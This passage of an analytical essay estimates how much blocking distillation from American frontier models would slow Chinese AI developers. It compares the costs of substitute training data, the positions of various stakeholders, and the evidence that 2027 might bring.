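Finally, in the model, distillation is a way to save compute, but its main effect may be to keep Chinese developers close behind American ones. According to *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, being months behind can reflect a predictable wait for access. An American company releases a model, Chinese developers find a way to use it, and they then need time for further training. If so, the lag depends on the American release schedule, and a developer that lost access might keep falling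 further behind. Evidence from reinforcement learning makes falling further behind unlikely for mathematics and code that a program can check, since Chinese developers can make progress there on their own. It is more plausible for new kinds of agent work.

### What could replace American outputs

A cut-off slows Chinese developers less if they can save compute by other means. If distillation from the best American models reduces the compute they need by a factor of k, and the substitutes together reduce it by a factor of j, the added lag is ln(k/j) / ln g years. With k = 3 and g = 12, the added lag is 5.3 months without substitutes and two months with substitutes that halve the compute needed.

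The table compares the cost of 500,000 checked examples of 20,000 tokens each, half as many examples as Lambert considers typical for fine-tuning. The costs for models that a developer runs itself are based on 100 billion active parameters and H100s at $2 an hour, running at a fifth of their top speed. Chips often generate text more slowly, so these costs could be several times higher. The cost for experts is based on one hour of work per example at $30 an hour.

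| Source of examples | Attempts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, half of the answers correct | 1 million | $1 million |
| The same, if defences spoil nine in ten attempts and the developer pays for all | 10 million | $10 million |
| An open-weight model, half of the answers correct | 1 million | $11,000 |
| The developer's own model, one correct answer in 50 | 25 million | $280,000 |
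| The developer's own model, one in 1,000 | 500 million | $5.6 million |
| Human experts | 500,000 | $15 million |

A large developer could pay any of these sums. The quality of the examples and the time needed to collect them matter more.

**Answers already collected** cost nothing more to use. In September, Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, almost seven times the figure it gave in February. If each exchange had only 1,000 tokens, they would contain 23 billion tokens in total, slightly more than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, but The News International writes that Anthropic "intercepted" them, so the developers may not have received all the answers.

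A collection of stored answers loses value as the model trained on it improves. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 by November, so Fable's stored answers no longer came from a model that was stronger overall. They may still help Moonshot with particular skills, and developers with weaker models can learn more from them. For the leading Chinese developer, stored answers probably supply most of what it needs from American models for a few months, but very little after a year.

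**Other American models** are the closest substitute for those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin reports that a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed its work and that the latest releases from Google and Meta had become attractive alternatives. The defences at OpenAI and Anthropic evidently hindered Moonshot but left it with other options. If the next-best American model is two months behind the best, switching to it should set a developer back by roughly two months at most in the skills it copies. Google and Meta could close this route by adopting similar defences, and the companies already share some information about distillation.

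Many uses of distillation don't need the best teacher model. Lambert writes in Interconnects that most distillation is routine processing of existing data, which developers could do with many models, though one usually works best.

**Open-weight teachers** are so cheap to run that cost hardly matters. They can replace nearly all American outputs in mathematics and routine programming, and they help weaker developers most. *The Gala, the Suburbs* reports the view that DeepSeek gives the rest of the Chinese industry a nearly leading base model, and that other companies then close much of the remaining gap through further training. Some people told the writer that this was a more efficient way of "copying the homework" than distillation. But the best Chinese developer has no better Chinese model to learn from, and American open-weight models were even further behind.

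A developer can replace examples from American models with ones its own model generates, provided that the model sometimes succeeds and a program can recognise success. If one answer in 50 is correct, this takes little compute. If only one in 1,000 is correct, the developer would need about 3,900 H100s for a month, a serious burden for a company that has just lost its rented chips. If the model never succeeds, more attempts are useless. Sequoia's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes learning from a stronger model as a cheaper substitute for part of an expensive discovery process. A developer without access to a stronger model has to pay for that discovery itself.

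**Human experts** can supply skills that no available model has. Their examples cost much more than a model's, but a developer may not need many. DeepSeek got a large improvement from a few thousand edited traces, and 5,000 examples at five hours each would cost $750,000 at $30 an hour. China has the experts, but Interconnected reported that it has no developed industry selling such data. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said distillation had allowed Chinese companies to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. Building those pipelines could take months, though a company would only have to do it once.

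Together, these substitutes should preserve most of the benefit in mathematics and ordinary programming, but much less in long agent tasks. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all block most distillation, it seems reasonable to guess that Chinese developers would fall a further one to four months behind. The added delay would be smaller if one of the three companies failed to do so.

### Who expects what

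The American official who told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for the narrower gap did not predict what a cut-off would do. Under the simple model, the effect could be modest even if the official is right. With a tenfold compute gap and g = 12, the expected lag is eleven months. If the actual lag is five months, other factors have shortened it by six. A twofold saving from distillation would account for just over three of those six months, more than half, so distillation would be the largest factor. Losing it would still set Chinese developers back by only about three months.

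If distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy, as the agencies claim, losing access to American models would slow them more. Cutting off access would test that claim much better than the scale of the campaigns does. AsiaOne reported that the two people familiar with Chinese developers who disagreed with the American official named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes of Chinese progress, and a company that loses an account keeps most of its engineering, algorithms and design.

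Anthropic expects the largest effect, but its estimate combines two policies. It argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop both distillation and the ways Chinese developers get around chip controls. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic called for tighter export controls in July while saying that Chinese competitors were closing the gap through distillation.

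The lower end of that range fits the simple model well. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Without distillation, an elevenfold gap means a lag of just under 12 months at g = 12, or 16 months at g = 6. A 24-month lead at g = 12 would require a 144-fold gap. Anthropic could still be right about the upper end if AI does more of the research, since a company with more chips would then also improve its methods faster. Without that, closing the known loopholes would not be enough to produce a 24-month lead.

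Chan doubts that distillation alone can explain Kimi K3 and credits the talent and resources that China has put into AI. This suggests that Chinese progress would not collapse if developers lost access to American models. It could still be delayed by several months, because even a skilled team can depend on one supplier for part of its work.

In February, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that restricting chip sales would be "far more impactful" than trying to block distillation, which he thought was "almost impossible" to block fully. He also wrote that the effect of distillation would be hard to measure as a number of months. His argument about enforcement has since weakened, because Anthropic's new defences seem to work much better than he expected, and both Z.ai and Moonshot reportedly felt the effect of better safeguards. However, Moonshot expects the time between its releases to double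 if it loses rented computing power, which strengthens his argument about chips.

Some people who train models expect the restrictions to harm Chinese progress even less, because they think the main gains come from a model's own attempts during reinforcement learning. Their argument is good for skills that a program can check quickly. The delay at Z.ai counts against it, since a company with years of experience training models should have been able to switch easily if fresh American outputs were only a convenience.

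tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, approach the problem from American proposals to slow AI development. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with domestic chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States, including smuggled chips, distillation and purchased training environments. They pay particular attention to distillation because it may matter a good deal and seems relatively easy to reduce.

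Access to American models could matter more if American companies slowed down than it does in normal competition. If the best American models stopped improving, a Chinese developer with the lags calculated above would catch up in about six months with distillation and in about eleven without. Distillation would also become easier during a pause, because developers would have more time to collect answers from the same model before a better one replaced it.

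### What 2027 could show

The chip rule and the better safeguards arrived within a few weeks of each other, so a longer lag in 2027 will not by itself show which one caused it. The dates help a little, because delays before the February 17 licence deadline are more likely to come from distillation defences, or from companies like Moonshot giving up new chip deals early.

Comparing companies would be more informative. ByteDance and Alibaba have far more compute than Moonshot. If Alibaba keeps most of its chips but its models still fall further behind after it loses access to Claude, distillation was probably important. If Moonshot falls further behind while companies with enough chips do not, chips were the bigger problem. The kind of weakness would also help identify the cause. A developer short of chips should produce smaller or later models that are weaker in most subjects, while one short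 of good examples might finish a very large model on time that is poor at long agent tasks.

| View | What would support it in 2027 |
|---|---|
| The US agencies: distillation is the core of Chinese development | Developers with plenty of chips fall back by six months or more soon after losing access, especially in programming and agent tasks |
| Anthropic: closing both routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months | The lag passes 12 months and keeps growing after both restrictions take hold |
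| Chan: Chinese talent and resources also explain the narrow gap | The lag grows by a few months at most, and new Chinese designs keep leading models competitive |
| Lambert: chip limits matter more | Companies that lose chips fall back much further than companies that lose only American outputs |
| Some people who train models: a cut-off does little harm | Developers without new American outputs release strong agent models on schedule |

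Evaluators will need more than one model and more than one test. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged by four to 14 months since 2023, so a single nine-month lag would not be unusual. According to SCSP, the gap in Epoch's index also grew from about three points in January 2025 to nine in November, before Anthropic had published its first accusations. In 2026, Epoch AI measured an open-weight gap of eight points, or four months, which implies that the frontier gains about two points a month. At that rate, a five-month delay would add roughly ten points to the gap, enough to notice if it lasts through several releases.

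Researchers would also have to know whether access had actually ended. If developers move from Claude to Gemini, a stable lag would show that the defences had failed to stop access, and would be little evidence of how Chinese companies manage without American outputs. Higher prices for resold accounts and more spending on Chinese experts would be better signs that distillation had become difficult. GLM-5.5 could be an early test if Z.ai reports where its fine-tuning examples came from and independent evaluators test the model on long tasks.
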